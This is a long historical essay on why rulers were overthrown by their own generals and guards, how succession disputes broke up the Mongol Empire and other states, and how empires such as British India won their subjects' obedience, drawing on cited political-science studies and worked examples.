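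Aemilian rebelled just after removing the threat he faced, as McMahon and Slantchev would expect. The period as a whole is harder for them to explain, because Rome had more coups than ever while Persians, Goths and others were invading. Their model has one general and one threat, whereas Rome had several armies, each of which probably cared most about its own frontier.

Some emperors were killed because their killers misunderstood their intentions. According to ancient accounts, in 275 a secretary who feared punishment forged a list of officers whom the emperor Aurelian supposedly meant to execute. The officers believed the list and killed Aurelian.

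*Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2021) analysed the deaths of 69 emperors, from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395. Forty-three of them (62 per cent) died violently. Disloyal agents did not kill all 43, since the count includes suicides and deaths in battle against foreign enemies.

Their fitted curve implies that about one new emperor in six would die violently within a year. The risk then falls, averaging about 2 per cent a year between the fifth and thirteenth years. After thirteen years it jumps and then declines again. A high early risk is plausible, since a new emperor had not yet found out whom he could trust. The pattern may also arise because weak emperors died early, leaving the stronger ones. The later jump is based on few reigns, and Ramos and colleagues chose the thirteenth year because it fitted the data best.

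Emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer than those who gained it in other ways, but an emperor's birthplace made no clear difference. Ramos and colleagues also cite research that links low rainfall to the murder of emperors, because hungry troops were more likely to mutiny.

### An Lushan

China's Tang dynasty gradually replaced its part-time soldiers with professionals who served long periods on the frontier. From 711 it put them under military governors, who could collect taxes and choose their own subordinates. The professionals were better troops, but their careers depended more on their governor than on the court.

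By 755 An Lushan, a general of Sogdian and Turkic background, governed three commands in the northeast with about 164,000 men, roughly a third of the frontier army. The court had few good troops near the capital. *Barbarians at the Gates?*, a study of the Tang frontier army, attributes his revolt to failures of supervision and finds no sharp division between Chinese and non-Chinese that would explain it. The court had let him hold three adjoining commands, two of them for over a decade, although senior officers were supposed to serve no more than four years in one place. It had also let the censors, the officials who reported misconduct, lose oversight of the frontier army.

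The emperor Xuanzong had plenty of warning. In early 755 An replaced 32 Chinese commanders with his own favourites, with the court's approval. According to Chinese histories, the emperor sent a eunuch to check on An, but An bribed the eunuch, who reported that An was loyal. When An marched in December, the emperor at first thought An's enemies had invented the news.

An took Luoyang, the second capital, in about a month. Two experienced generals withdrew to the mountain pass that protected the main capital, Chang'an, but a eunuch at court accused them and the emperor had them executed. The chief minister then made the general who replaced them leave the pass and attack. The general lost, and the rebels took Chang'an in July 756. As the emperor fled, his bodyguards killed the chief minister and forced the emperor to have his favourite consort strangled. The emperor's son took the throne a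 few weeks later.

The rebel leaders had no better control over their own side. An's son had him killed in January 757, one of An's generals killed the son, and that general's son then killed him. The Tang recovered both capitals in 757 with help from the Uyghurs, a steppe people, and won the war in 763. But to end it, the court let several rebel generals keep their armies and territory.

### The Janissaries

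The Ottoman sultans tried to avoid the problem by creating soldiers with no other loyalties. From the late fourteenth century they staffed the Janissaries, their standing infantry, mainly with Christian boys whom officials took from Balkan villages, converted to Islam and trained. A Janissary was legally the sultan's slave. He could not practise a trade or marry while he served, so he had no business or family to favour over the sultan.

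These restrictions weakened during the sixteenth century. Janissaries married, opened shops and enrolled their sons. The corps grew from about 13,000 men in the 1560s to nearly 40,000 by 1609, and its payroll had more than 100,000 names by the early nineteenth century, though far fewer men could fight. Holders of pay certificates could sell them. Many certificates ended up with officers, officials and clergy, so the people best placed to audit the payroll profited from leaving it unchecked.

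The Janissaries controlled the streets of Istanbul and had allies among its craftsmen and clergy. Between 1622 and 1807 they helped remove at least six sultans. They murdered Osman II in 1622 after he apparently planned to replace them with a new army, and in 1807 they helped depose Selim III, who had begun to build one. Their privileges gave them good reason to defend the existing order, which made them dangerous to any sultan who wanted to change it. McMahon and Slantchev's model omits this danger because it treats the general's benefit as fixed.

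Mahmud II prepared more carefully. He appointed loyal officers, won over leading clergy and strengthened the artillery before he announced a new force of drilled troops in 1826. When the Janissaries revolted that June, his gunners shelled their barracks. Thousands died, and he abolished the corps. This left him with a half-trained army, which lost a war with Russia in 1829. In December 1832 the army of Muhammad Ali, his own governor of Egypt, beat Mahmud's troops at Konya in Anatolia, and Mahmud had to ask Russia for protection.

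### How modern dictators lost office

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Svolik counted 316 dictators who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional procedure. He could establish the cause for 303 of them.

| How they lost office | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
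| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, but the insiders were not always soldiers. For example, the cases include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964. The figures leave out dictators who died in office or left according to the rules, so they don't mean that two-thirds of all dictators fell to insiders.

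Svolik argues that insiders can restrain a dictator only by threatening to remove him. If he gains power a little at a time, they may hesitate until it is too late. A few dictators, such as Stalin, became so strong that their colleagues could no longer credibly threaten them. Such rulers usually lost power in other ways: Stalin to a stroke, Saddam Hussein to a foreign invasion and Muammar Qaddafi to an uprising.

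### The price of safety

Rulers have tried many ways to protect themselves from their own forces, a practice political scientists call coup-proofing. Most of these methods made the army worse at its job or gave the ruler a new group to fear.

| Remedy | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Song China moved units and commanders regularly | Generals led troops they barely knew |
| Divided commands | The emperor Diocletian made Roman provinces smaller and gave many of them separate governors and generals | More officials to pay, and more people had to agree before an army could march |
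| Hostages | Japan's shoguns made regional lords leave their wives and heirs in Edo, now Tokyo | Lords had less money for defence |
| Eunuchs | Later Tang emperors put eunuchs in command of the palace army | Inexperienced commanders, who also came to choose emperors |
| Slave soldiers | Abbasid caliphs in Iraq relied on Turkish slave troops | Skilled fighters, who killed four caliphs between 861 and 870 |
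| Parallel forces | Saddam Hussein built up the Republican Guard beside the regular army | The regular army got worse equipment, and the two forces coordinated poorly |

Japan's hostage system worked for more than two centuries. In 1862, with Western warships off the coast, the government relaxed it so that the lords could spend more on defence, and their families went home. Several of the lords overthrew the government within six years.

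China under the Song dynasty shows the exchange most clearly. Its founder was a general whose troops put him on the throne in 960, and he persuaded his senior commanders to retire on generous terms. According to VoxChina's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, an emperor's chance of being deposed by the elite had risen to almost 50 per cent in the late Tang, but fell considerably from the Song onwards. The Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power* counts five of the twelve late Tang emperors as deposed by the elite. No general overthrew the Song, but in 1127 it lost northern China to the Jurchen, invaders from Manchuria.

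The political scientist Wang argues in *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* that an elite able to act together can strengthen the state but can also overthrow the ruler, a trade-off he calls the sovereign's dilemma. He finds that emperors with short reigns often ruled a strong state, while those with long reigns ruled a weak one. A ruler's safety can therefore be a poor guide to the empire's strength.

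Modern coups are less likely to succeed where presidential guards or militarised police operate outside the military's command, according to research by the political scientist Erica De Bruin presented in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*. But creating such a force can provoke the revolt it is meant to prevent, as Selim III found. Keeping suspect officers away from the capital can stop them organising a coup there, but they can still prepare a war from outside it. Inkstick, an online magazine, reports the political scientist McLauchlin's conclusion that dictators who concentrate power in their own hands are especially prone to rebellions by part of the army.

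Rulers may also choose mediocre generals, though scholars dispute whether this makes sense. Egorov and Sonin argue that it can, because an able deputy is better at judging when betraying the ruler would benefit him. McMahon and Slantchev reply that a ruler would do better to hire an able general and give him fewer resources. In their model, a general of competence 4 with one unit of resources is as strong as a general of competence 1 with four, but the second army costs four times as much. This is a good argument if strength is all that matters, but soldiers in other units may also follow a famous general, even if his own budget is small.

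Founders of dynasties faced the worst form of this problem, because they needed brilliant commanders to win power. *Determinants of political purges in autocracies*, a study of the founders of seven Chinese dynasties, notes that such officers might still see the new emperor as one of themselves. The first Ming emperor had many of his old generals killed. When one of his sons rebelled soon after the emperor's death, the court had few experienced commanders left to fight him.

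Co-optation, or giving potential opponents a share of office, income or status, is less wasteful. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that it explains why regimes founded in rebellion usually last so long. Their leaders had to trust commanders during a long war, so both sides have reason to believe each other's promises afterwards. The Ming purges show that a shared war isn't enough. Svolik adds that councils with regular meetings and formal rules help, because they let a ruler's allies see whether he is keeping his promises. Aurelian's officers had no such way to check whether the forged list was real.

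### Losing the ruler or losing the empire

Disloyal agents have removed rulers far more often than they have ended states. Ghana survived as a state after its army and police overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah in 1966, and the state also survived in most of Svolik's 205 cases. Each time the Janissaries helped to remove a sultan, another member of the Ottoman family took the throne, and the empire outlasted the corps by almost a century.

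Guards and palace troops usually want the state to survive because it pays them. Governors are more dangerous to an empire if they control both soldiers and taxes, because they can then survive without the capital's support. In Mughal India after 1720, the governors of Hyderabad, Awadh and Bengal still acknowledged the emperor but kept more and more of the revenue and passed their offices to relatives. The empire lost most of its territory to such governors and to conquest, although an emperor remained in Delhi until 1857.

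Rome and Tang China fall between these extremes. From 260 to 274 a breakaway state held Gaul and, for much of that time, Britain and Spain. Meanwhile, the rulers of Palmyra in Syria came to control much of the east. The emperor Aurelian had recovered both territories by 274. The Tang dynasty lasted another 144 years after An Lushan's revolt but never fully regained control of the northeast. In 907 a military governor deposed its last emperor, and China was divided among several states for most of the following century.

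Revolts can also damage an empire by drawing troops away from its frontiers. The Tang recalled much of its western army to fight An Lushan, and the Tibetans took the land it had guarded. In the autumn of 763, a few months after the rebellion ended, they occupied Chang'an for about two weeks.

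## Succession and the break-up of the Mongol Empire

Even a ruler whose guards and generals never overthrow him eventually dies and has to be replaced. The Mongols built the largest land empire in history in about 75 years, but a succession dispute split it while it was still growing.

### Conquest

In 1206 an assembly of steppe leaders recognised Temüjin, who had beaten the other tribes of Mongolia, as Chinggis (or Genghis) Khan. He invaded northern China in 1211 and the Khwarazmian Empire, which covered much of Central Asia and Iran, in 1219. His descendants took Kyiv in 1240, Baghdad in 1258 and the last of southern China in 1279.

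Mongol soldiers rode horses, and most brought several spares, so their armies could move much faster than armies on foot. Wet weather probably helped by growing more grass for the horses. According to *The Chinggisid Crisis of the mid-fourteenth century* (Biran and Landa, 2024), Chinggis made his conquests during Mongolia's wettest period of the past millennium.

Chinggis organised his men into units of ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand. He broke up most of the tribes he defeated and scattered their men among these units, under commanders he had chosen. This left few tribal chiefs with a following to lead in revolt.

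Horsemen are of little use against city walls, so the Mongols recruited siege engineers. Chinese engineers served in their western campaigns, and in 1273 engineers from the Middle East built the catapults that forced the surrender of Xiangyang, a fortress city that blocked the way into southern China. A city that submitted at once could usually expect to pay tribute and supply troops, while one that resisted risked a massacre. The Uyghurs, for example, submitted in 1209 and kept their king. Each surrender gave the Mongols more soldiers and specialists, which made further conquest easier for several decades.

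### Choosing a khan

The Mongols believed that Tengri, the sky god, had given one family the right to rule the earth. Biran and Landa explain that any member of that family could in theory become khan, and that the empire was the family's joint property. Chinggis gave his brothers and his chief wife's four sons shares of people and pasture, and most of these shares passed to their descendants. He also decreed that only an assembly, the kurultai, could choose a great khan to stand above the other rulers, according to OpenStax's *Chinggis Khan and the Early Mongol Empire*.

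This system let the princes and commanders pick a capable adult, which mattered to people who lived by war. But it also produced more claimants in every generation. If four brothers have three sons each, and each of those sons has three sons, the brothers' father will have 12 grandsons and 36 great-grandsons, many with followers of their own.

| Great khan's death | Who governed in the meantime | What followed |
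|---|---|---|
| Chinggis, 1227 | His youngest son, Tolui | An assembly confirmed Ögedei, whom Chinggis had named, in 1229 |
| Ögedei, 1241 | His widow, Töregene | She secured the election of her son Güyük in 1246 |
| Güyük, 1248 | His widow, Oghul Qaimish | Tolui's son Möngke won in 1251 and purged his opponents |
| Möngke, 1259 | Nobody whom all sides accepted | Rival assemblies elected two of his brothers in 1260 |

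The empire had no elected great khan for about ten of the 32 years between 1227 and 1259. Delays in electing one could also affect campaigns. The Mongol army in Hungary withdrew in 1242, a few months after the great khan Ögedei died, though historians disagree about whether his death was the reason.

### Two khans and four khanates

Möngke died while fighting in southern China, without naming an heir. His brother Kublai was also on campaign there, and their youngest brother, Ariq Böke, was in charge in Mongolia. Each held his own assembly. Ariq Böke had the support of the traditional homeland and much of the family, but Kublai controlled northern China, which supplied the Mongol capital with grain, and he cut off the shipments. Ariq Böke sent a cousin, Alghu, to take over Central Asia and find supplies there, but Alghu kept them and changed sides. Ariq Böke surrendered in 1264.

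Kublai won the title, but the other branches no longer took orders from him. Allsen writes in *Grand Qans and Il-qans, 1265–1295* (2009) that tensions that had surfaced at earlier accessions became permanent divisions during this war, and that by 1264 there were four independent khanates. Kublai's Yuan dynasty ruled China and Mongolia, the Ilkhanate ruled Iran, the Chagatai Khanate ruled Central Asia, and the Golden Horde ruled the lands around the Volga. The Golden Horde and the Ilkhanate were fighting each other by 1262, and Kaidu, a grandson of Ögedei, fought Kublai and his successor until 1301.

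The empire's split did not immediately weaken the Mongols, since Kublai completed the conquest of southern China fifteen years later. The khanates made peace in 1304 and kept a sense of belonging to one family, but they never reunited.

### The crisis of the fourteenth century

The khanates then had succession troubles of their own. Biran and Kim (2024), in *The Empire of the Great Khan*, date the Yuan conflicts from 1307, when Kublai's grandson Temür died. Eight emperors reigned in the next 26 years, and a short civil war in 1328 led to purges of senior commanders. Only one emperor between Kublai and the last Yuan ruler in China lived past 35, so most had no grown son to succeed them. Biran and Landa suggest that heavy drinking and repeated marriages between related families may have contributed to these early deaths.

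The ruling line of the Ilkhanate ended in 1335, when its ruler Abu Said died without an heir. Berdibeg, who became khan of the Golden Horde in the late 1350s, killed twelve of his brothers and one of his sons. When he died soon afterwards, the line that had ruled the Horde for a century ended too. Chinggis still had many other descendants, but military commanders now picked obscure ones as khans and governed in their names. Many of these commanders had married into his family.

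In China, popular rebellion brought down the Yuan. Floods, droughts and locusts caused repeated famines, and the government spent 20 to 30 per cent of its budget on relief. By the 1350s inflation was so severe that relief sent in paper money could lose its value on the way. Zhu Yuanzhang, a peasant whose family suffered famine in the 1340s, became a rebel leader and then the first Ming emperor. His army drove the Yuan court back to Mongolia in 1368.

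### Was succession to blame?

Distance, an obvious rival explanation, does less to explain why the empire split in 1260 than why Kublai could not force the other Mongol rulers back under his rule. A prince on the Volga needed months to reach an assembly in Mongolia, and a khan in China could hardly supervise an army in Iran. But the empire already stretched from Korea to the Volga by 1241, and it held together for almost two more decades.

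The Mongols had also run short of good pasture to conquer. Hungary and Syria could feed only a limited number of horses. This may be one reason Möngke's brother Hülegü withdrew most of his army from Syria in 1260, before Egypt's Mamluks defeated the rest at Ain Jalut. Biran and Landa attribute the fourteenth-century crisis mainly to the end of expansion. Conquest had given khans loot to share with their followers, who saw victory as a sign that Heaven favoured the ruling family. Once the conquests stopped, soldiers became more loyal to their own commanders than to the khan.

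Religion and local culture probably widened the split between the khanates more than they caused it. Berke, the Muslim khan of the Golden Horde, had reason to resent Hülegü's killing of the caliph in Baghdad, but both men also claimed the pastures of Azerbaijan. Most of the western khans adopted Islam only decades later.

Plague came too late to explain the empire's split. The earliest confirmed outbreak of the Black Death was in what is now Kyrgyzstan in 1338 and 1339, three years after the Ilkhanate's ruling line ended. Biran and Landa find no concrete evidence that it reached China. The plague hurt the Golden Horde more, and Poland took one of the Horde's former tributaries in 1349 without meeting resistance. A few years later, however, the Horde's army had recovered enough to capture Tabriz in Iran.

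The best explanation combines succession with the family shares. A disputed election is much more dangerous when the princes already have their own armies, herds and taxpayers, because the losers can return to their own lands and rule there. This explains the split of the 1260s well but the end of the Yuan only in part, since famine and rebellion might have defeated a united court too.

Chinggis Khan's family ruled parts of the empire long after it broke up. *The Golden Horde, c. 1260–1502*, in Biran and Kim (2024), dates the end of the Horde to 1502, and Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Mongols* dates the end of the Central Asian line to 1678. Descendants of Chinggis ruled Crimea until Russia annexed it in 1783.

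### Why naming an heir creates a rival

An autocrat's supporters want to know who will reward them after he dies. If he names nobody, they have reason to prepare for a fight or to back a plausible usurper early. But naming an heir gives that person a following and a motive to get rid of him. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem, and the economist Gordon Tullock argued that a young heir eases it because he has time to wait.

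Suppose that a king is 45, that he and any heir will live to 60, and that a coup has an even chance of success. A son of 20 who waits will reign for 25 years. A coup now would give him an even chance of 40 years, or 20 on average, so he does better to wait. A brother of 42 who waits will reign for only 3 years, but a coup would give him 9 on average. If everyone expected the king to live to 70, even the son would do better to rebel, because waiting would leave him only 15 years on the throne.

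### The European evidence

European monarchies used several succession rules, so researchers can compare them. For *Delivering Stability* (2014), Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited. Under seniority, the throne passed to the ruler's brothers before any of his sons. In elective monarchies, the elite chose the ruler, usually from within the royal family. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him out, or if he died in a civil war.

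| | Primogeniture | Election | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age at accession | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| Average age gap to successor | 22 years | 15 years | 10 years |

Rulers reigned longer under primogeniture partly because they came to the throne younger, so the annual risk of deposition is a better measure. That risk was 75 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election, after allowing for changes over time. It was still 63 per cent lower when Kokkonen and Sundell also accounted for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

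Secure kings might have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, so their security may have led to the rule rather than resulted from it. To check this, they compared periods within the same states and found that the risk of being deposed was about two-thirds lower under primogeniture. This is good evidence, though it excludes laws that failed immediately, because they counted a new succession law only if the first ruler to inherit under it survived his first year. They also found that kings succeeded by brothers were at least four times as likely to be deposed as kings succeeded by sons. This evidence is weaker, because whoever overthrew a king could also keep his son off the throne.

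Primogeniture could put a child or an incompetent adult in charge. States that used it were at first more likely to lose monarchs to foreign enemies, and this disadvantage lasted two or three centuries. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, which reports on later research covering 27 monarchies, notes that election and brother succession produced adult rulers who were readier for battle. But primogeniture was also associated with fewer civil wars when monarchs died.

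Kokkonen and Sundell suggest that primogeniture also helped states survive. Of the 19 states that used it throughout, ten still existed at the end of the period and foreign enemies had conquered only one. All eleven that never used it had disappeared, nine of them through conquest. But several of those nine, including Serbia, Bosnia and the Byzantine Empire, lay in the path of Ottoman expansion, and the Ottomans never used primogeniture either.

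### Killing brothers

An Ottoman sultan's sons all had a claim to the throne, as Mongol princes did, but the empire passed undivided to one of them. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries the princes usually governed provinces while their father lived, and when he died the winner was often the one who reached the capital first with the support of the Janissaries. After the conqueror Timur captured Bayezid I in 1402, Bayezid's sons fought each other for more than a decade, and later sultans learned from this the danger of leaving the succession unsettled. A law code attributed to Mehmed II allowed a new sultan to execute his brothers for the sake of order, and Mehmed III had nineteen of his brothers strangled in 1595.

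A brother who escaped could cause trouble for years. Cem, who lost to his brother Bayezid II in 1481, had proposed dividing the empire. He fled to Rhodes, and Bayezid paid Christian powers to keep him in custody until Cem died in 1495.

The killings prevented partition but nearly ended the dynasty, which by 1640 had only one surviving adult male, Ibrahim. From the seventeenth century the sultans mostly confined their male relatives to the palace instead, and the throne usually passed to the oldest. Confined princes couldn't raise provincial armies, but few had any experience of government, and palace factions always had another prince who could replace the sultan.

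*Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that relatives generally reduced a European monarch's risk of deposition. Male relatives mainly protected against threats from people outside the family. This probably wouldn't have held for Ottoman princes, because a European king's brother could often keep his lands and rank without taking the throne, while an Ottoman prince who lost the succession usually died.

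### Alexander's heirs

Alexander the Great had too few heirs. When he died in Babylon in 323 BCE, aged 32, his half-brother Arrhidaeus was unfit to rule and his wife Roxane was pregnant. His generals made both Arrhidaeus and Roxane's newborn son kings, with the general Perdiccas as regent. Perdiccas's own officers murdered him within three years. Alexander's mother had Arrhidaeus killed in 317, and Cassander, who ruled Macedon, had the boy killed around 310.

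The surviving generals began to call themselves kings in 306 BCE. Mongol commanders needed puppet khans because only the founder's family could claim the title, but the Macedonians had no such rule. By about 275 the generals' families held three large kingdoms, based in Egypt, Syria and Macedon. The Egyptian one lasted until 30 BCE, so here too the successor states survived far longer than the united empire. An adult son might have kept the army together for a time, but he would still have needed the generals to govern the distant provinces.

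### How much a ruler's age mattered

Haywood found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, whatever the emperor's age at accession. An emperor therefore had nearly a 7 per cent chance of losing the throne or dying in any year, and only one in eight could expect to reign for more than thirty years. This suggests that old age did not end most reigns, because emperors who came to the throne late would then have had much shorter ones.

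This suggests that coups, wars and disease at any age ended many reigns before old age could. Ageing may still have mattered, because an emperor's risk of being overthrown could have fallen as he secured his position while his risk of natural death rose, leaving the overall risk of his reign ending roughly constant. Many emperors also came to the throne young, which makes an effect of age harder to detect.

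Where rulers were rarely overthrown, the length of their reigns depended heavily on their age when they took office. *Survival and longevity of European rulers* (Madarász, Fazekas-Pongor and colleagues, 2023) covers rulers since 1354. Hereditary and other rulers in southern Europe typically took office at 27 and stayed for 27 years, while popes took office at 64 and stayed for 9 years, and the doges of Venice at 70 and stayed for 6. The figures leave out anyone who died before 40, which somewhat exaggerates the hereditary rulers' reigns, but not enough to explain the gap.

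Electing old men also reduced the crown-prince problem. The papacy and Venice had no designated heir, and a cardinal or nobleman who lost one election could expect another chance within a decade. Venice kept electing doges until Napoleon's army ended the republic in 1797.

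## How empires obtained obedience from the people they ruled

A ruler with loyal generals and an undisputed heir still needs millions of people to pay taxes and obey officials. He can force them to, but soldiers and spies are expensive. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180, which is more than any premodern empire could have paid for.

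### Why consent is cheaper

The political scientist Margaret Levi assumes in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that rulers want as much revenue as they can get, and asks what stops them from taking more. Subjects have bargaining power if they control something the ruler needs, such as land or soldiers. The ruler also faces the transaction costs of finding out what people owe, supervising the collectors and punishing evasion. His time horizon matters too, because a ruler who expects to fall soon has little reason to leave anything for later. *A predatory democracy?*, a study of taxation in classical Athens, applies the same reasoning to politicians who bargained with a poor majority.

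Suppose a ruler taxes 100 villages at 10 each a year. A village that pays only from fear costs 6 a year to police, while one that pays willingly costs 1. If 20 villages pay willingly, policing costs 500 and the ruler keeps 500. If cutting the tax to 8 raises the number that pay willingly to 80, he collects 800, spends 200 on policing and keeps 600. Even a ruler who cares only about revenue therefore gains by cutting the tax. But if he must first spend 250 on land surveys and courts to win the villages over, he recovers the money only in the third year, so he won't do it if he expects to rule for only two years.

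Levi calls paying taxes quasi-voluntary compliance when people choose to pay but know that the government punishes those who don't. They are more willing to pay if they think the ruler keeps his promises and their neighbours are paying too. Legitimacy also reduces the need for enforcement. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) defines it as popular acceptance of officials' right to govern, and people who accept that right need less monitoring. Competent government alone doesn't produce legitimacy. Levi (2019) argues that people also need a justification they can accept for who holds power, and foreign rulers often struggle most to provide one.

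### Ways of winning obedience

The cheapest method was usually indirect rule, in which an empire governed a territory through its existing local rulers. The Qing dynasty ruled China's mountainous southwest through hundreds of native chiefs, who kept much of the revenue. *The Balancing Act of Indirect and Direct Rule* (Fang and Kung, 2024) describes how the Kangxi emperor refused a governor's request to remove the chiefs in 1686 because he suspected that his officials wanted the chiefs' wealth. In 1715, Japan restricted exports of copper, which China needed for coins. The Yongzheng emperor, who reigned from 1722 to 1735, then replaced many chiefs in copper-rich areas with Chinese officials. He mostly removed chiefs with weak forces and left the stronger ones in place, much as Levi's model would predict.

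Rulers also won obedience by sharing offices and status. The Mughal emperor Akbar, a Muslim, gave Hindu Rajput princes high military commands and in 1564 abolished a poll tax on non-Muslims. His great-grandson Aurangzeb restored the tax in 1679. Many Rajputs rebelled that year, though probably more over who should rule the Rajput state of Marwar than over the tax. Rome extended citizenship to people in its provinces, and Chinese dynasties chose officials by examination, so ambitious subjects could rise within the state instead of fighting it.

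A conqueror who lacked a justification for ruling could find one in religion. After Cyrus of Persia took Babylon in 539 BCE, he claimed that Marduk, the city's own god, had chosen him. Law could also help justify an empire's rule in matters of property and family life. The Ottomans let Christian and Jewish communities settle most marriages and inheritances in their own courts.

A ruler can also use law to make a promise that people believe. In 1793 the East India Company, which then governed Bengal for Britain, fixed the land tax there permanently. It recognised the zamindars, who had collected the tax for earlier rulers, as landlords who could sell or bequeath their estates as long as they paid. This gave them good reason to want British rule to last. But the government couldn't raise the tax as land became more valuable, and the arrangement came largely at the expense of tenants, who had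 little legal protection against higher rents until 1859.

### British India in numbers

India had about 300 million people around 1900. The Indian Civil Service, which filled the most senior government posts, never had more than 1,200 members, according to Ewing's *Administering India*. *The Evolution of British Rule*, a textbook chapter, uses a wider definition and counts fewer than 3,500 top officials in 1900. A still wider count in 1904, which left out only the worst-paid posts, included about 6,500 Europeans.

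| | European | Mixed descent | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts paying £800 a year or more, 1904 | 1,263 | 15 | 92 |
| Posts paying £60 to £800, 1904 | 5,205 | 5,420 | 16,283 |
| Soldiers, 1907–08 | 74,000 | | 154,000 |

The soldiers in the last column include some British officers of Indian regiments. India also had about 145,000 regular police, almost all of them Indian. Together the army and police came to little more than one per 1,000 inhabitants. The American army's counterinsurgency manual of 2006 gives 20 per 1,000 as the usual minimum for fighting a rebellion. At that rate India would have required 6 million men, so the British could hold it only while most Indians did not resist.

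Indians also paid for the army. It cost £17.6 million in 1907–08, about as much as the land tax had raised in 1900–01. Taxes on alcohol and drugs brought in another £6.2 million in 1907–08, customs £4.9 million, opium £3.6 million and salt £3.3 million. Britain needed Indian clerks who could read the local records to collect this revenue. Indian judges heard most cases in the lower courts. Britain could not have replaced its Indian soldiers with British ones, because its regular army had only about 250,000 men for the entire empire.

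The British had learned the danger of this dependence in 1857, when many Indian soldiers of the Bengal army rebelled. *The Evolution of British Rule* lists their grievances, including high taxes, the recruitment of low-caste men, and cartridges greased with cow and pig fat, which offended Hindus and Muslims. Other Indians, including several princes and troops from Punjab, helped the British win. Fewer than one soldier in five had been British before the revolt. Afterwards the government raised the share to about one in three and put most of the artillery in British hands. It also built railways. *India Its Administration and Progress*, an account from the early 1900s, reports that a regiment had needed three or four months to march from the coast to Lahore in 1857 but by then could get there from Calcutta in a week.

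The British also stopped annexing the territory of Indian princes. *Britain in India, 1858–1947* cites a count of 688 princely states in the 1890s, of which only a dozen or so were large and important. All the states together covered 45 per cent of the land and held a quarter of the people. The princes paid for their own governments and had about 100,000 soldiers. Most knew they would lose their thrones if the British left.

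### Did indirect rule prevent rebellion?

Simple comparisons of direct and indirect rule are misleading because rulers consider the risk of rebellion when choosing between them. The Qing imposed direct rule on weak chiefdoms, so if those places stayed peaceful afterwards, it might only be because they were unable to fight.

Replacing indirect rule with direct rule can make it harder for an empire to suppress revolts. In late eighteenth-century Mexico, the Spanish crown took over tax collection from provincial elites, who had profited from it. Garfias and Sellars (2022) argue in *When State Building Backfires* that such reforms make local elites less willing to put down revolts. In their model, a village rebels if its gain, minus the punishment it expects, exceeds the value of the work it gives up, so revolt becomes more likely when elites are less willing to punish it.

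Suppose a village gains 5 by rebelling but loses 4 if punished, while working would bring it 4 in a normal year and 2 in a drought. It will rebel in a normal year only if the chance of punishment is below 25 per cent, but in a drought it will rebel if the chance is below 75 per cent. If disaffected elites become less willing to punish rebels, and the chance of punishment falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the village will revolt in the next drought. Elites who expect the government to fall have even less reason to defend it.

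Garfias and Sellars found that droughts in Mexico caused only small local revolts until Napoleon invaded Spain in 1808 and weakened royal authority. In the war of independence that followed, insurgents were more active in drought-hit areas where the tax reform had cost local elites more. This is fairly strong evidence that a government can weaken itself, at least in the short term, by taking power from the people who keep order for it.

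The evidence from India is contradictory. In *Conquest and Conflict*, Verghese and Teitelbaum (2019) studied the Naxalites, Maoist rebels who draw much of their support from low castes and indigenous tribes. Across 589 districts between 1980 and 2011, they found more conflict where British influence had been greater. They measured influence by years of direct rule or, in princely states, by the number of guns in the salute the British gave the prince. They blame British policies that favoured landlords, ranked castes and filled the bureaucracy with upper-caste officials.

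Mukherjee (2018) found the opposite, that indirect rule left behind the inequality and weak government that helped Maoists take control. The British chose which states to annex, so he used the timing of European wars, which affected those choices, to separate the effect of indirect rule from the reasons the British chose it. In *Colonial Institutions and Civil War* (2021) he adds that the Maoists failed in the districts of Raipur and Bilaspur, which had been under direct rule and were more developed than the former princely areas nearby.

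The studies disagree partly because they classify the same areas differently. Mukherjee treats rule through zamindars as a kind of indirect rule, while Verghese and Teitelbaum count those areas as British provinces. Both studies link rebellion to powerful landlords. But they measure rebellion decades after the British left, so they are poor evidence about which system kept the British safer.

In 1940 a line divided France into a zone under German military government and one administered by the French government at Vichy. Ferwerda and Miller compared municipalities close to the line and found less resistance on the Vichy side, which suggests that an occupier benefits from letting local people govern. Matthew Kocher and Nuno Monteiro replied that the Germans had drawn the line to keep an important railway, and railways attracted saboteurs. Their objection is serious because the comparison works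 only if places on either side of the line were otherwise alike.

### When partners want to leave

People who help run an empire learn skills they can use to govern without it. *The British and the Indian Educated Elite*, another textbook chapter, describes how lawyers trained in English law became critics of British rule. Most members of the Indian National Congress, founded in 1885, were upper-caste, Western-educated Hindus. They asked for more posts in the Indian Civil Service, less military spending, and the self-government Canada already had.

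The Congress became a mass movement under Mohandas Gandhi. From 1920 he urged Indians to boycott British courts, schools and cloth, and so withdraw the cooperation on which the government depended. When the Congress demanded in 1942 that the British leave at once, the government arrested its leaders and used more than fifty battalions to suppress the unrest. It succeeded, but it had an unusually large army in India because of the war. In February 1946 about 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, and British ministers could no longer assume that Indian forces would obey them. By then about half of the civil service was also Indian.

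Nationalism, the belief that a people should have its own state, changed what Indians would accept in exchange for obedience. Better courts or more jobs can satisfy people who object to bad government, but not those who object to being ruled by foreigners. Nationalism therefore makes consent harder for an empire to obtain, and may make it impossible.

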